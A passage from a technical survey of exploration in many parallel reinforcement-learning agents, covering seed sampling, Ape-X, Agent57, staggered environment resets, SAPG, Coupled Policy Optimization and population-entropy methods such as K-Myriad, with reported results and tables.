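| Posterior sampling per episode | At the start of each episode | Adaptivity |
| Thompson resampling | At every action, even without new data | Commitment |
| Seed sampling | When new data arrive | – |

In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through random networks of 100 nodes. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9% higher for the optimistic agents and 191% higher with Thompson resampling. Lack of commitment therefore raised regret more than lack of diversity did on this task, which is a reason for caution about adding randomness to each decision to fix redundant exploration.

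These problems are small and artificial, and the agents began with a correct prior, meaning that their initial probabilities matched how the experimenters generated the environments. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) reports results on a problem closer to robotics, in which a cart has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. An agent can push left, push right or do nothing. Each push carries a small penalty, and there is a reward only while the pole is upright and steady, which random actions hardly ever achieve. Each group learned for 20 seconds of simulated time, and then a single test agent used everything its group had learned. As the number of agents grew, the test reward rose quickly to a high level with seed sampling, but improved much more slowly or not at all with the three other methods.

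The same team then tested neural networks, which can't compute an exact posterior, on the pole problem. Here each agent's seed consists of a random starting network and a fixed list of small errors. The agent adds these errors to the rewards in the shared data before training, so different agents learn slightly different things from the same data. For comparison, 100 agents used a common method that takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise the action that looks best. They never received a reward. The seeded agents learned to balance the pole, and they performed better in larger groups. To save computation, the team trained at most 30 networks and assigned each additional agent to one of them at random, which did not seem to hurt performance much.

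### Guarantees from 2025

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy noted in 2018 that seeding still lacked a mathematical theory. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides part of one for a related method. In its setting, N agents go through K episodes of H steps each in the same unknown environment. In every episode, each agent adds fresh random noise to the pooled rewards and plans with the noisy rewards, and the agents combine what they have learned when the episode ends. To keep the problem manageable, the method groups similar situation-action pairs into Γ blocks and learns one value for each block.

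If the agents keep all their past data and the grouping is perfect, their total regret in the worst case is at most of order

H^(5/2) × Γ × √(KN)

up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by N shows that the regret per agent falls in proportion to 1/√N, so an agent in a group of 100 loses about a tenth as much as it would alone. This may sound like the disappointing square root from the bandit problem, but it is much better news. The bound depends on N and K only through their product, which is the total number of episodes that the group has run. By this measure, 100 agents need only a hundredth as many episodes each as a single agent does to reach the same average performance.

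Imperfect grouping of actions adds an error term that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. If a block combines two actions with different values, more agents will measure the block's average more precisely but still won't distinguish the two actions.

Chen's team note that storing all past data becomes impractical for large groups, so they also analyse a version that keeps only the latest episode. Over K episodes, this version needs K times less storage, but its regret bound is √K times higher. Because the bound grows in proportion to K, it does not guarantee any improvement from one episode to the next, and guarantees better performance only when agents are added. Discarding old records loses a good part of the value of pooling them.

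Simulation results matched the predicted trend. The simulations used up to 50 agents in small random environments with at most 30 situations and 30 actions. The result for each group size was the worst from 500 environments.

The guarantee shows that randomised agents can share data between episodes with almost no loss. It doesn't cover seed sampling itself, because Chen's agents draw new noise for each episode and combine their results only when the episode ends. The main advantage claimed for seed sampling was that agents could react to one another in the middle of a long task, and the evidence for that benefit still comes mostly from simulations.

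### From the proofs to trained models

These theorems all assume that the designer can choose how random the searchers are, but a trained model's spread of behaviour depends on its training. Suppose that 100 copies of a model search a long list of equally likely boxes, but training has left the model with only five fixed search orders. However the copies choose among the five, the group can't do better than five independent searchers, and if the orders are unrelated, its speed-up is 3 instead of about 50. A million copies would also have a speed-up of 3, even though their random choices would be independent, as the theorems require. The effective sample size has a similar ceiling when errors are correlated.

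The kind of randomness matters as well as the amount. A language model makes a fresh random choice for each word, which by itself resembles Thompson resampling more than a seed. But each choice also depends on what the model has already written, so a plan it happens to write in the first minute can steer the next hour's work, much as a seed would. Experiments are needed to determine whether this provides enough commitment on long tasks and whether the plans differ enough between copies.

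Seed sampling with neural networks also conflicts with running a population of exact copies. In the cart experiments, the agents differed because they used up to 30 differently trained networks. A company that wants the same weights in every copy would have to put the seed somewhere else, for example in each copy's instructions. No theorem here guarantees that different instructions would make a model behave in usefully different ways.

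The proofs also assume that a searcher recognises the treasure when it opens the box, that what is true for one agent is true for all, and that a bad choice loses only time or reward. Coding agents often can't tell whether a repair is good until much later. Their users want different things, which increases situational variety but makes one agent's results less useful to the next. A coding agent's exploratory action might also delete a customer's files, whereas a bad choice in a bandit problem only lowers the score.

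I expect the general pattern of these results to carry over in weaker form: a group needs some source of differences among its members, it often needs surprisingly little communication, and adding randomness to every action is a poor way to create those differences. Simulator experiments with trained populations can test how much of this holds when agents learn their behaviour instead of following a designer's formula.

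## Simulator experiments with one policy run by many actors

Simulators are easy to copy and mistakes in them hurt nobody, so researchers have used them to train much larger populations than would be practical in the real world. The usual design divides the work between actors and a learner. Each actor runs the policy in its own copy of the simulator and sends its records to a shared store. The learner trains on those records and sends the new weights back to the actors. Apart from a short delay in copying, every actor runs the same network, so the actors differ only by chance and by the settings the designer gives them.

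### Ape-X

Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced Ape-X, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games with 360 actors. Later agents have long since beaten its scores, but its control experiments bear directly on redundancy. The system works as follows:

1. Each actor plays its own game and records every step as a transition, which consists of the situation, the action, the points gained and the next situation.
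2. The actor gives each transition a priority, which is higher the more the outcome differed from the network's prediction.
3. The transitions go into a shared memory that holds about two million of them, and the oldest drop out.
4. The learner draws batches of 512 transitions, favouring those with high priority, and updates the network about 19 times a second.
5. The actors fetch the latest weights about every 2.8 seconds.

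Each actor also has its own fixed rate of random action, written ε. With N actors numbered from i = 0 to N − 1, the rate is

ε_i = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))

The first actor therefore acts at random 40% of the time. The last does so at a rate of 0.4^8, or about once in 1,500 actions. Half of the actors have rates below about 1.6%. The last actor has a 52% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a random one, so it can follow the current policy deep into a game. The first has only a 0.6% chance of making even ten decisions without a random one, but it keeps trying actions that the policy would neglect.

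After five days of training, Ape-X had a median score of 434% across 57 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Rainbow, an earlier agent that trained for ten days on one graphics processor, scored 223%. Ape-X scored about twice as high but used 114 times as much experience, with 22.8 billion frames of play compared with Rainbow's 200 million.

### Quantity and diversity in Ape-X

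Horgan and colleagues trained the system with between 8 and 256 actors for 35 hours on six games. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, even though the learner made the same number of updates each time. But adding actors changed several things at once. The table gives estimates calculated from the team's reported speeds, for a memory of one million transitions. The middle column shows a control in which 32 actors stored every transition eight times.

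| | 8 actors | 32 actors, records stored 8 times | 256 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct new records per second | 290 | 1,160 | 9,250 |
| Time to refill the memory | 58 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average uses of each distinct record | 34 | 8 | 1 |
| Different rates of random action | 8 | 32 | 256 |

The control tested whether fresh data could explain the gains. When the memory refills quickly, its contents come from recent versions of the policy, which may make them more useful. The 32 actors with duplicated records had data as fresh as the 256 actors did, but scored lower. Duplication sometimes made results worse, presumably because the duplicates pushed older and different records out of the memory.

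Eight copies of a record were less useful than eight separate records, which is direct evidence that redundancy matters to a learner of this kind. Horgan and colleagues describe the data from 256 actors as more diverse. But it also contained eight times as many distinct records, so the control can't show whether the larger group would have kept its advantage if its actors had behaved more alike.

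Another control came closer to testing behavioural variety by replacing the full range of ε, the rate of random action, with six fixed values. The full range did slightly better overall, which suggests that fine gradations in ε add little. Variety could still matter, because six different rates provide a good deal of it. Giving all the actors a single rate would have been a stronger test.

The team also compared the priority system with drawing records uniformly. Both improved with more actors, but at 256 actors the priority system did at least as well as uniform drawing in seven of nine games. A larger pool apparently helps more when the learner can pick out the surprising records.

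Ape-X scored −0.6 in Pitfall! and about 50 in Private Eye, two games in which a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward. Its actors added different amounts of noise to the policy, but none had its own plan to pursue, which seed sampling would have provided.

### Agent57 and adaptive exploration

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gave the actors more meaningful differences. It builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which adds a novelty bonus to the game's points. The bonus is larger for situations that the actor has not yet met in the current episode, and larger still if they have been rare throughout training. Each of 32 settings combines a weight on this bonus with a discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, and 0.9999 roughly 10,000.

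In Agent57, a single network learns all 32 policies and receives the number of the current setting as an input. Actors with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently, much as copies of a language model might if they received different instructions. The difference is that the Agent57 network learns what each number means during training.

Never Give Up chose among its settings uniformly, so it used unhelpful ones as often as helpful ones. In Agent57, each actor has a small bandit algorithm that chooses a setting for the next episode. The algorithm favours settings that earned high game scores in the last 160 episodes, but half the time it picks at random. Each setting therefore gets at least about 1.6% of the episodes on average, so the algorithm can still detect when a setting that was useless early in training becomes useful. In some games, including Gravitar and Crazy Climber,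 the best choice moved from exploratory settings to ones with a longer time horizon and more weight on points. In others, such as Hero, one kind of setting remained best throughout.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, whereas Never Give Up had beaten it in 51. Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within the first five billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it in the last game, Skiing.

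When Badia and colleagues added adaptive selection of settings to R2D2, an older agent without a novelty bonus, its score on ten difficult games rose by nearly 20% on a scale capped at human level. An improved version of Never Give Up gained less. The R2D2 result is weaker evidence for diverse exploration than it may appear, because the settings varied only the discount factor and the agent also used the method to choose its best policy for the final test.

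Teaching one network many policies can also make it worse at representing some of them. In one small test, an agent had to find a coin in an empty room, and touching the coin ended the episode. A novelty-seeking policy learns to avoid the coin so that it can keep visiting new squares. As the weight on novelty increased, the network got worse at representing the policy that fetches the coin. Separate networks for game points and novelty largely solved the problem, and removing this separation from Agent57 lowered its score on the difficult games by more than 20%.

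The number of frames needed to learn a game varies between agents. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a later agent, MEME. In Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 763,000 after 90 billion. But in Alien, MEME had reached only a third of Agent57's final score after a billion frames. How much more a population can learn from further experience therefore depends on the learner as well as the actors.

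### When thousands of simulators restart together

Ape-X's memory mixes records from many moments of many games. In on-policy training, by contrast, the learner updates the policy only with data that the current policy has just collected, and then discards that data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used on-policy algorithm, and researchers often run it with thousands of simulators on one graphics processor. To update the policy frequently, they use short rollouts, recording only a few steps from every simulator before each update. Each simulator then continues from where it stopped.

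Suppose a task takes 100 steps, rollouts are five steps long, and 512 simulators start together. Each batch then contains 2,560 records but leaves out 95% of the task. The first batch covers only steps 1 to 5, and the second covers only steps 6 to 10. After 20 updates the simulators reach the end and restart together, so the 21st batch covers steps 1 to 5 again.

Using more simulators produces more records of the same five steps. The records differ, so they improve the estimates for those steps, but even with a million simulators, that update would contain no information about the rest of the task. By the time the simulators return to the opening, the learner may have forgotten what it learned there.

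*Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies a remedy in which the simulators start at different points in the task. In the example, the program would divide the simulators into 20 groups of 25 or 26. Before training, it would use random actions or the untrained policy to move one group five steps into the task, another ten steps, and so on. Each batch would then contain about 128 records from every five-step slice of the task.

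Over a full cycle of 20 updates, both schedules produce 2,560 records from each slice. Staggering changes only how those records are divided among the updates. This makes it an unusually clean test of variety, because the amount of data is the same under both schedules and all the actions come from the current policy.

### Results with staggered resets

Bharthulwar and colleagues began with an artificial task in which an agent moves along a chain of levels and must learn which of 20 actions is correct at each. They used 512 simulators, five-step rollouts and tasks of 50 to 500 steps. As the task got longer, performance fell with synchronised restarts but stayed high with staggered ones. Synchronised restarts did best when agents had to master one level before moving to the next, since this forced them to learn the early levels properly.

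The team also measured forgetting directly, as how far accuracy on each level fell below its previous best. The average drop was 0.21 with synchronised restarts and 0.015 with staggered restarts. The error in the learner's predictions of future reward jumped whenever all the simulators restarted.

The next experiments used simulated robots, with ten training runs for each method. Staggering made learning faster or more reliable on tasks such as stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block and carrying a box. It also helped a second training algorithm with 24,576 simulators of a robot hand that had to throw or regrasp objects. It made no clear difference for a humanoid learning to walk. The researchers attribute this to the humanoid falling at unpredictable times, which puts the simulators out of step even without staggering.

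A smaller experiment, with three runs per setting, varied the rollout length in the 100-step cube-stacking task. The table gives the millions of simulated steps needed to pass 75% success.

| Rollout length | Synchronised restarts | Staggered restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 steps | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 steps | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 64 steps | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| 100 steps | 49.6 | 49.6 |

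Staggering more than halved the experience needed with eight-step rollouts, but made little difference with longer ones. On this task, a developer could have avoided most of the waste by lengthening rollouts from 8 to 16 steps. Longer tasks would presumably need longer rollouts for the same effect.

The team then varied the number of simulators and measured the time needed to reach 70% success. With synchronised restarts, cube stacking stopped getting faster beyond about 1,024 simulators, and box carrying became much slower at 6,144. With staggered restarts, training time kept falling up to the largest number tested, which was more than 6,000. This fits the idea that the additional synchronised simulators were producing redundant data. The result is also encouraging for developers who want identical copies, because all the simulators ran the same policy and differed only in how far they had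 got through the task.

### Staggered resets in safe reinforcement learning

A narrow slice of data is a particular problem when a policy must keep harm below a limit. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping the total cost of entering hazardous areas below 25 per episode. Episodes last 1,000 steps but rollouts last only ten, so with synchronised restarts the learner sees the cost of a complete episode only once every 100 updates, or five times in a training run of 500 updates. That total also includes costs incurred by many older versions of the policy.

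With staggered restarts, every batch contains all 100 slices of the episode. The learner can add up the average costs of the slices to estimate the cost of a whole episode after each update. Lim and Yoo also add a safety margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of simulators grows. These are their results for the simpler of two robots, averaged over eight runs:

| Method | Simulators | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
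|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| Staggered | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| Staggered, with margin | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Staggered, with margin | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Staggered, with margin | 32,000 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Staggering halved the cost, but the mean was still slightly over the limit until the learner used a margin. The first two rows differ in more than variety, because the staggered learner also had a much more recent estimate of the cost. With more simulators, the learner could estimate the cost more precisely and be less cautious.

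Lim and Yoo also compared two ways of collecting 80,000 records per update. Without the margin, the first robot's reward was 20.5 with 2,000 simulators running 40-step rollouts and 21.2 with 8,000 simulators running ten-step rollouts. The second robot's reward was 32.6 with the smaller group and 32.2 with the larger. When the learner used the margin, the larger group did better with both robots. The extra simulators therefore seem to have helped mainly by reducing uncertainty about cost, rather than by supplying experience that longer rollouts could not.

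For the same number of simulated steps, the short-rollout method generally earned less reward than conventional training on full episodes. With 8,000 simulators, however, it reached similar rewards in much less time. This makes it attractive in a simulator, but a fleet of real robots or coding agents may have to limit how many steps it takes.

### More data, fresher data and more varied data

Adding actors usually makes the data more plentiful, fresher and more varied all at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results. Larger batches can make this even harder by also changing how the learner updates its policy.

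*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) examines how the number of parallel simulators affects PPO's updates. PPO limits how far the policy can move from the version that collected the latest batch. If a larger batch leads the learner to make more small adjustments before it collects new data, the policy stays tied to the same older version for longer. In that case, adding simulators makes each update less noisy and more conservative.

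The team separately tested the effect of more cautious policy updates on a simulated walking task with 512 different robot bodies. When the agent stopped improving, they tightened the limit on how much each update could change the policy, and the agent immediately began to learn again. Each update had been overshooting a good solution. If the team had only added simulators, they might have seen the same recovery and credited it to more varied experience.

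In Kinetix, a varied set of two-dimensional physics problems, standard configurations stopped improving before ten billion steps. Beukman and colleagues found that a single policy kept improving up to a trillion steps when they used more than a million simulators and the same small adjustments. So a population can benefit from being very large even if its members aren't trained to differ, at least when the problems are varied.

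Staggered resets come closest to isolating the effect of variety, but they vary the situations in each batch, not the actors' behaviour. An experiment that isolated behavioural variety would compare actors that behave alike with actors that behave differently, while holding constant the number of distinct records, their age, how often the learner uses them and the size of its updates. The closest experiment here is Ape-X's comparison of six rates of random action with 256, which found only a slight difference.

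## Simulator experiments with populations trained to differ

A developer with thousands of simulators can run one policy in all of them, or divide them among several policies that behave differently. Both arrangements produce the same number of records. Several teams have compared them, mostly with simulated robot hands and walking robots. The results depend on how much the policies differ and on how the learner uses their data.

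### Why PPO stops improving

In *SAPG*, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) trained simulated robot hands with PPO and changed the number of simulators to vary how much data each update used. On two tasks, the final score stopped rising beyond a certain number of simulators, although higher scores were possible, since another algorithm reached them.

Singla and colleagues attribute this to the way a PPO policy explores. For each joint, the policy computes a mean movement and adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve. About 68% of the resulting movements lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and 95% within two. When tens of thousands of hands hold an object in much the same way, most of them try much the same movement. Researchers developed PPO with about 100 simulators, and at that scale extra samples helped reduce noise. With more than 10,000, Singla and colleagues argue, many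 of the samples are nearly identical.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for a different plan, as it was for the agents that guessed afresh at every step of a long chain. If a joint's movements add up over 16 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit per step typically leaves the joint about 4 units from its planned position. A second policy whose mean differs by one unit in the same direction at every step moves it 16 units away.

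### One leader and five followers

Singla's team proposed split and aggregate policy gradients (SAPG), which trains six policies at once. One of them, the leader, is the policy that the team wants to end up with. The other five, the followers, supply it with varied data. On the harder tasks, each round of training works as follows:

1. The program divides 24,576 simulators into six blocks of 4,096 and gives each policy one block.
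2. Each policy controls the robots in its block for 16 steps, which produces 65,536 records.
3. Each follower learns from its own records by ordinary PPO.
4. The leader learns from its own records and from an equally large random sample of the followers' records.
5. Before the leader uses a follower's record, the program multiplies its influence by a weight: the leader's probability of taking that action divided by the follower's.

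If a follower took an action with probability 0.2 and the leader would have taken it with probability 0.1, the record gets a weight of 0.5. Without this correction, the leader would give too much influence to actions it rarely takes.

The six policies share most of one network. Each has its own list of 32 learned numbers (16 on easier tasks), which the network receives as an extra input. The designer can also give each follower a different-sized bonus for acting randomly, much as Ape-X gave its actors different rates of random action.

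The four hard tasks use a robot arm and hand with 23 joints in all. The table shows the average number of successes per episode after 20 billion simulated steps, over five training runs. Where the team tested SAPG with two settings of the randomness bonus, the table shows the better result.

| Task | PPO | DexPBT | SAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object and hold it at a target | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
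| Throw an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Turn an object to a target orientation | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |
| Turn an object, using two arms | 1.7 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

DexPBT, an earlier method, also trains six policies, but each learns only from its own data. It periodically replaces the worst policies with altered copies of the best, and the discarded policies' data is lost. SAPG outperformed DexPBT, which suggests that a varied population benefits considerably from pooling its data. In a further test, SAPG did much worse when its leader stopped using the followers' data.

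Using more of the followers' data didn't help, however. The leader normally samples about a fifth of it. When it used all of it, it did much worse on two easier tasks that used only a hand, and slightly worse on lifting and throwing. On the one-armed turning task, it learned faster at first but ended up performing worse. Singla's team thinks the followers' data gives noisier guidance and eventually outweighs the leader's own.

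### What happens when every policy learns from all the data

The team also tried a version of SAPG without a leader, in which each policy learned from its own records and an equally large sample of the other policies' records. This version performed much worse on every task, even though it seems to make fuller use of the pooled experience.

The likely reason is that all six policies pursue the same reward. If one discovers a slightly better grip and all six learn from that record, they all become more likely to use that grip, and soon none of them tests the alternatives. In the leader-follower design, only the leader learns directly from the discovery, so the other followers can keep improving different grips, one of which may turn out to be even better. Singla and colleagues offer this convergence as a possible explanation, but they did not measure it in the version without a leader.

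The SAPG paper measured variety in ordinary SAPG by testing how well simple statistical models could compress the situations the robots encountered. SAPG's situations were harder to compress than PPO's, which indicates more variety. But a robot that lifts and turns an object also encounters more situations than one that can barely pick it up, so some of the variety may be a result of SAPG's success rather than its cause.

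### How much of the plateau comes from duplicated data

Beukman and colleagues found another reason for PPO's low scores, which was that large batches left the learner with few adjustments to its network. With 16 steps from each of 24,576 simulators, a PPO learner collects 393,216 records per round. It divides them into batches and adjusts the network after each one. Singla's team used batches of 98,304 records, which gave four adjustments per pass through the data. The simulator's default for several tasks is 16,384, which gives 24.

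Beukman's team took the SAPG code and restored the default batch size without changing anything else. PPO scored much higher and gained more from additional simulators. SAPG also improved, but its lead over PPO shrank. Part of the apparent redundancy in experience therefore arose because the learner made too few updates to use its data well. Duplicated actions may account for the lead that SAPG kept.

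SAPG doesn't remove every kind of redundancy either. Bharthulwar and colleagues improved it too by staggering restarts, so even six different policies can produce a narrow batch if they are all at the same stage of the task.

### How distant data lose value

The weights in SAPG create a cost for variety. If a follower behaves very differently from the leader, most of its records get weights near zero and a few get enormous ones, so those few dominate the leader's estimates. The importance-weight effective sample size measures the damage. For n records with weights w1 to wn, it is

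(w1 + … + wn)^2 / (w1^2 + … + wn^2)

If all the weights are equal, this comes to n. If one weight is far larger than the rest, it comes to about 1.

Suppose a robot can push or pull in some situation, and the leader pushes 90% of the time. The table shows how much 1,000 records from a follower are worth to the leader, depending on how often the follower pushes.

| Follower pushes | Weight of a push | Weight of a pull | Effective sample size |
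|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1.13 | 0.5 | 941 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 610 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 123 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.10 | 12 |

A moderate difference does little harm, but a follower that almost always pulls provides only about ten pushes in 1,000 attempts, and the leader's estimate depends almost entirely on those few pushes.

The loss is much greater for a robot with many joints, because the weight for a whole movement is the product of the weights for its joints. If two policies have equal noise in each of 23 joints and their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every joint, about 79% of the effective sample remains. A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation leaves 24%, and half a standard deviation leaves 0.3%.

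This measure doesn't show whether the records contain anything new. If all six policies were identical, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be as high as possible, even if most of the records repeated one another. The effective sample size for correlated observations, by contrast, falls when copies make the same errors, so a population could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

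### Coupled Policy Optimization

*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAPG's followers often drift too far from the leader. Its method, Coupled Policy Optimization (CPO), keeps the leader and followers but ties each follower to the leader.

The team sets a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. This number measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. For a follower's records, the average gap between a weight and 1 is at most

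√(2 × KL divergence)

With a divergence of 0.02, for example, the average gap can't exceed 0.2. A small average gap helps but doesn't guarantee a large effective sample. If one weight in 10,000 is 1,000 and all the others are 0.9, the average gap is 0.2, but the effective sample size is about 1% of the records. The argument for the limit therefore depends on experiments as well as the theorem.

The program enforces the limit only approximately, by adding a term to each follower's training objective. This term trains the follower on the leader's records, making it more likely to take the actions the leader took, especially those the follower itself estimates to be good. A single setting controls how strongly the term pulls the follower towards the leader.

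Shitanda and colleagues measured the effective sample a quarter of the way through training, as a share of all leader and follower records:

| Method | Turning a cube in one hand | Turning an object with arm and hand |
|---|---|---|
| SAPG | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| CPO, weakest pull in the comparison | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| CPO, strongest pull in the comparison | 94.1% | 93.8% |

The leader's block makes up about 17% of the records. By this measure, SAPG's combined pool was less useful to the leader than that block alone. The measure probably overstates the harm, because PPO limits the influence of some extreme weights, but it shows how far the followers had drifted.

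The final scores below are again averaged over five runs with 24,576 simulators. The first two rows show total reward, and the others show successes per episode.

| Task | PPO | DexPBT | SAPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a cube (Shadow Hand) | 10,661 | 10,294 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| Turn a cube (Allegro Hand) | 10,439 | 13,239 | 11,989 | 14,421 |
| Lift and hold | 0.8 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
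| Throw | 15.7 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Turn an object | 1.0 | 2.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Turn an object, two arms | 1.4 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 35.3 |

On many tasks, CPO matched SAPG's final score in about half as many steps. But each step took more computation, and the pull towards the leader alone increased training time by about 24%.

CPO's sevenfold gain on the two-armed task falls to 24% when measured against the 28.6 successes that Singla's team had reported for SAPG on the same task. The two studies' results for DexPBT on the one-armed turning task also differ, with 23.2 successes in one and 2.9 in the other. Shitanda's version of SAPG gave each policy one distinguishing number instead of 32, which may have affected its results.

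CPO brought no clear gain in lifting or throwing. Shitanda's team compared the policies directly and found that SAPG's followers had not drifted noticeably from the leader on the lifting task, so limiting drift could correct little. The followers had drifted far from the leader on the two turning tasks in the effective-sample table. SAPG used the randomness bonus on those two tasks but not on lifting or throwing, and further tests showed that the bonus consistently pushed the policies apart.

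The team worried that the pull towards the leader might also bunch the followers together. It therefore trained a classifier to guess which policy had produced each situation and action, and rewarded followers for being recognisable. After the team tuned this reward for performance on the two cube-turning tasks, the classifier did no better than guessing at random among the six policies. Removing the reward made little difference to the scores, but removing the pull towards the leader lowered them. The team didn't use the reward on the arm-and-hand tasks.

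The most successful populations on the cube tasks consisted of policies that a trained classifier couldn't tell apart. Small differences may be enough to give the leader useful data. But CPO might instead work mainly by making the leader's updates more stable, in which case the variety among its policies would matter less. Comparing CPO with six policies that stay identical under the same training scheme would help distinguish these explanations.

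### Entropy of a population's visits

A researcher can also reward variety for its own sake, before giving agents any task. The usual measure is state entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its time evenly over many situations. An agent that divides its time equally among N situations has an entropy of log N.

De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, apply this to m agents, each in its own copy of an environment. Let d1 to dm describe how the agents divide their time among situations, and let the mixture be the average of these distributions. Write H for entropy and D for KL divergence. Then

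H(mixture) = average of H(di) + average of D(di from the mixture)

The identity holds because the surprise at a visit, −log(mixture), equals −log(di) plus log(di/mixture). Averaging these two parts over each agent's visits, and then over the agents, gives the two terms.

Two agents in a building with eight rooms show how it works, with entropy in bits:

| How the agents spend their time | Average entropy | Average divergence | Entropy of the mixture |
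|---|---|---|---|
| Both cover the same four rooms | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each covers a different four rooms | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both cover all eight rooms | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If no two of the m agents ever visit the same situation, the divergence term reaches its maximum, log m, which is one bit for two agents and 5.6 bits for 50. If the agents' entropies are also equal, together they cover as much as one agent with m times as many equally visited situations.

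Specialists are preferable to identical generalists because agents have limited time, and uncoordinated searchers repeat one another's work. The identity alone doesn't show this, since the last two rows of the table give the same total. If eight agents each have time to visit one of eight rooms, they visit 5.25 different rooms on average when they choose at random, and all eight when each has its own. De Paola and colleagues therefore train the agents on the entropy of one round of actual visits. Every agent receives the same score, computed from all the agents' visits, and uses it to adjust its own policy.

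They also argue that specialists' visits settle into a predictable pattern sooner, because each has a smaller area to cover, and they prove a bound on the number of observations needed. The bound is so loose that it gives little indication of how large the advantage is in practice. For one agent that spreads its time evenly over 43 squares, it requires almost 70 million observations to get within half a unit of the true entropy with 95% confidence.

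The team tested two, four and six agents in grid worlds with 43 squares. One world had two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, and the other was a maze. In half the tests, the environment sometimes replaced an agent's chosen move with a random one. For comparison, the team trained a single policy to maximise the entropy of the same number of trips. The specialised agents achieved higher entropy and visited more squares in all the worlds.

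De Paola's team then used one trip per agent as training data for a separate learner. For each possible goal square, the team gave recorded moves a reward of 1 if they reached that square and 0 otherwise, then trained the learner without further exploration. The learner reached far more of the goals with the specialists' data than with the single policy's data. Pooling varied experience directly helped the learner, though the worlds were very small.

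### K-Myriad

De Paola, Mutti and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale with a successor method, *K-Myriad*. They trained 1,000 simulated four-legged robots, called ants, with 1, 10 or 50 policies. The policies share the lower layers of a network, and each has its own small set of output layers. With 50 policies, each controls only 20 ants.

The program can't count visits in a continuous space, so it estimates entropy from distances. For each situation an ant encounters, the program measures the distances to the nearest situations in the pooled record, including those from other ants. Large distances mean high entropy, so a policy can raise the common score by taking its ants to places where no other ants go.

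Where the ants could move freely, a single policy achieved the highest entropy. Ten policies came close, and 50 learned more slowly. De Paola and colleagues explain this by the amount of data per policy, since each population had to divide 1,000 ants among its policies. Ten policies achieved better coverage when given more trips in total. On terrain with stepped pyramids or caves, 50 policies achieved higher entropy with less experience, so the benefits of specialising outweighed the smaller share of data.

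The team also measured how far each agent's visits diverged from those of all the others. The average rose with the number of policies in every environment:

| Environment | 10 policies | 50 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Maze | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Pyramids | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Caves | 0.88 | 1.04 |

The highest divergence comes from 50 policies on open ground, but a single policy covered more there. Policies can diverge widely and still cover little if each stays in its own small area. A developer who measured only the differences between agents would have picked the wrong population for open ground.

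Finally, the team gave the ants a task that rewarded them only for reaching a goal. It tried all 50 policies, kept the one that reached the goal most often, and trained it further with PPO. This policy learned faster at first than one that had explored alone, because it already went near the goal, but the other policy caught up by the end. Both did far better than a policy that started from random weights and had to learn to walk first.

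### Older methods for keeping a population varied

The idea of choosing from a stock of different behaviours is older and comes largely from evolutionary computing. An evolutionary program makes random changes to a population of controllers, tests them and keeps some for the next round. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which keeps the controllers whose behaviour differs most from anything seen before, regardless of their progress on the task. It works well in mazes where heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end, but in a large open space it can keep producing new behaviours that are useless.

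Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune's MAP-Elites (2015) also selects for quality. The user chooses features of behaviour, such as how much a walking robot uses each leg, and divides the possible values into a grid. The program stores the best controller it has found for each cell. A new controller competes only with the one in its own cell, so a fast hopping gait can't replace a slow crawl in another cell. That year, Antoine Cully and colleagues used such an archive to help a damaged six-legged robot find a gait that still worked.

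Researchers call such approaches quality-diversity methods. These methods require a way to compare behaviours, and comparing them pair by pair can be misleading. If two of three policies are identical and the third is completely different, the average difference between pairs is fairly high, even though the group contains only two behaviours.

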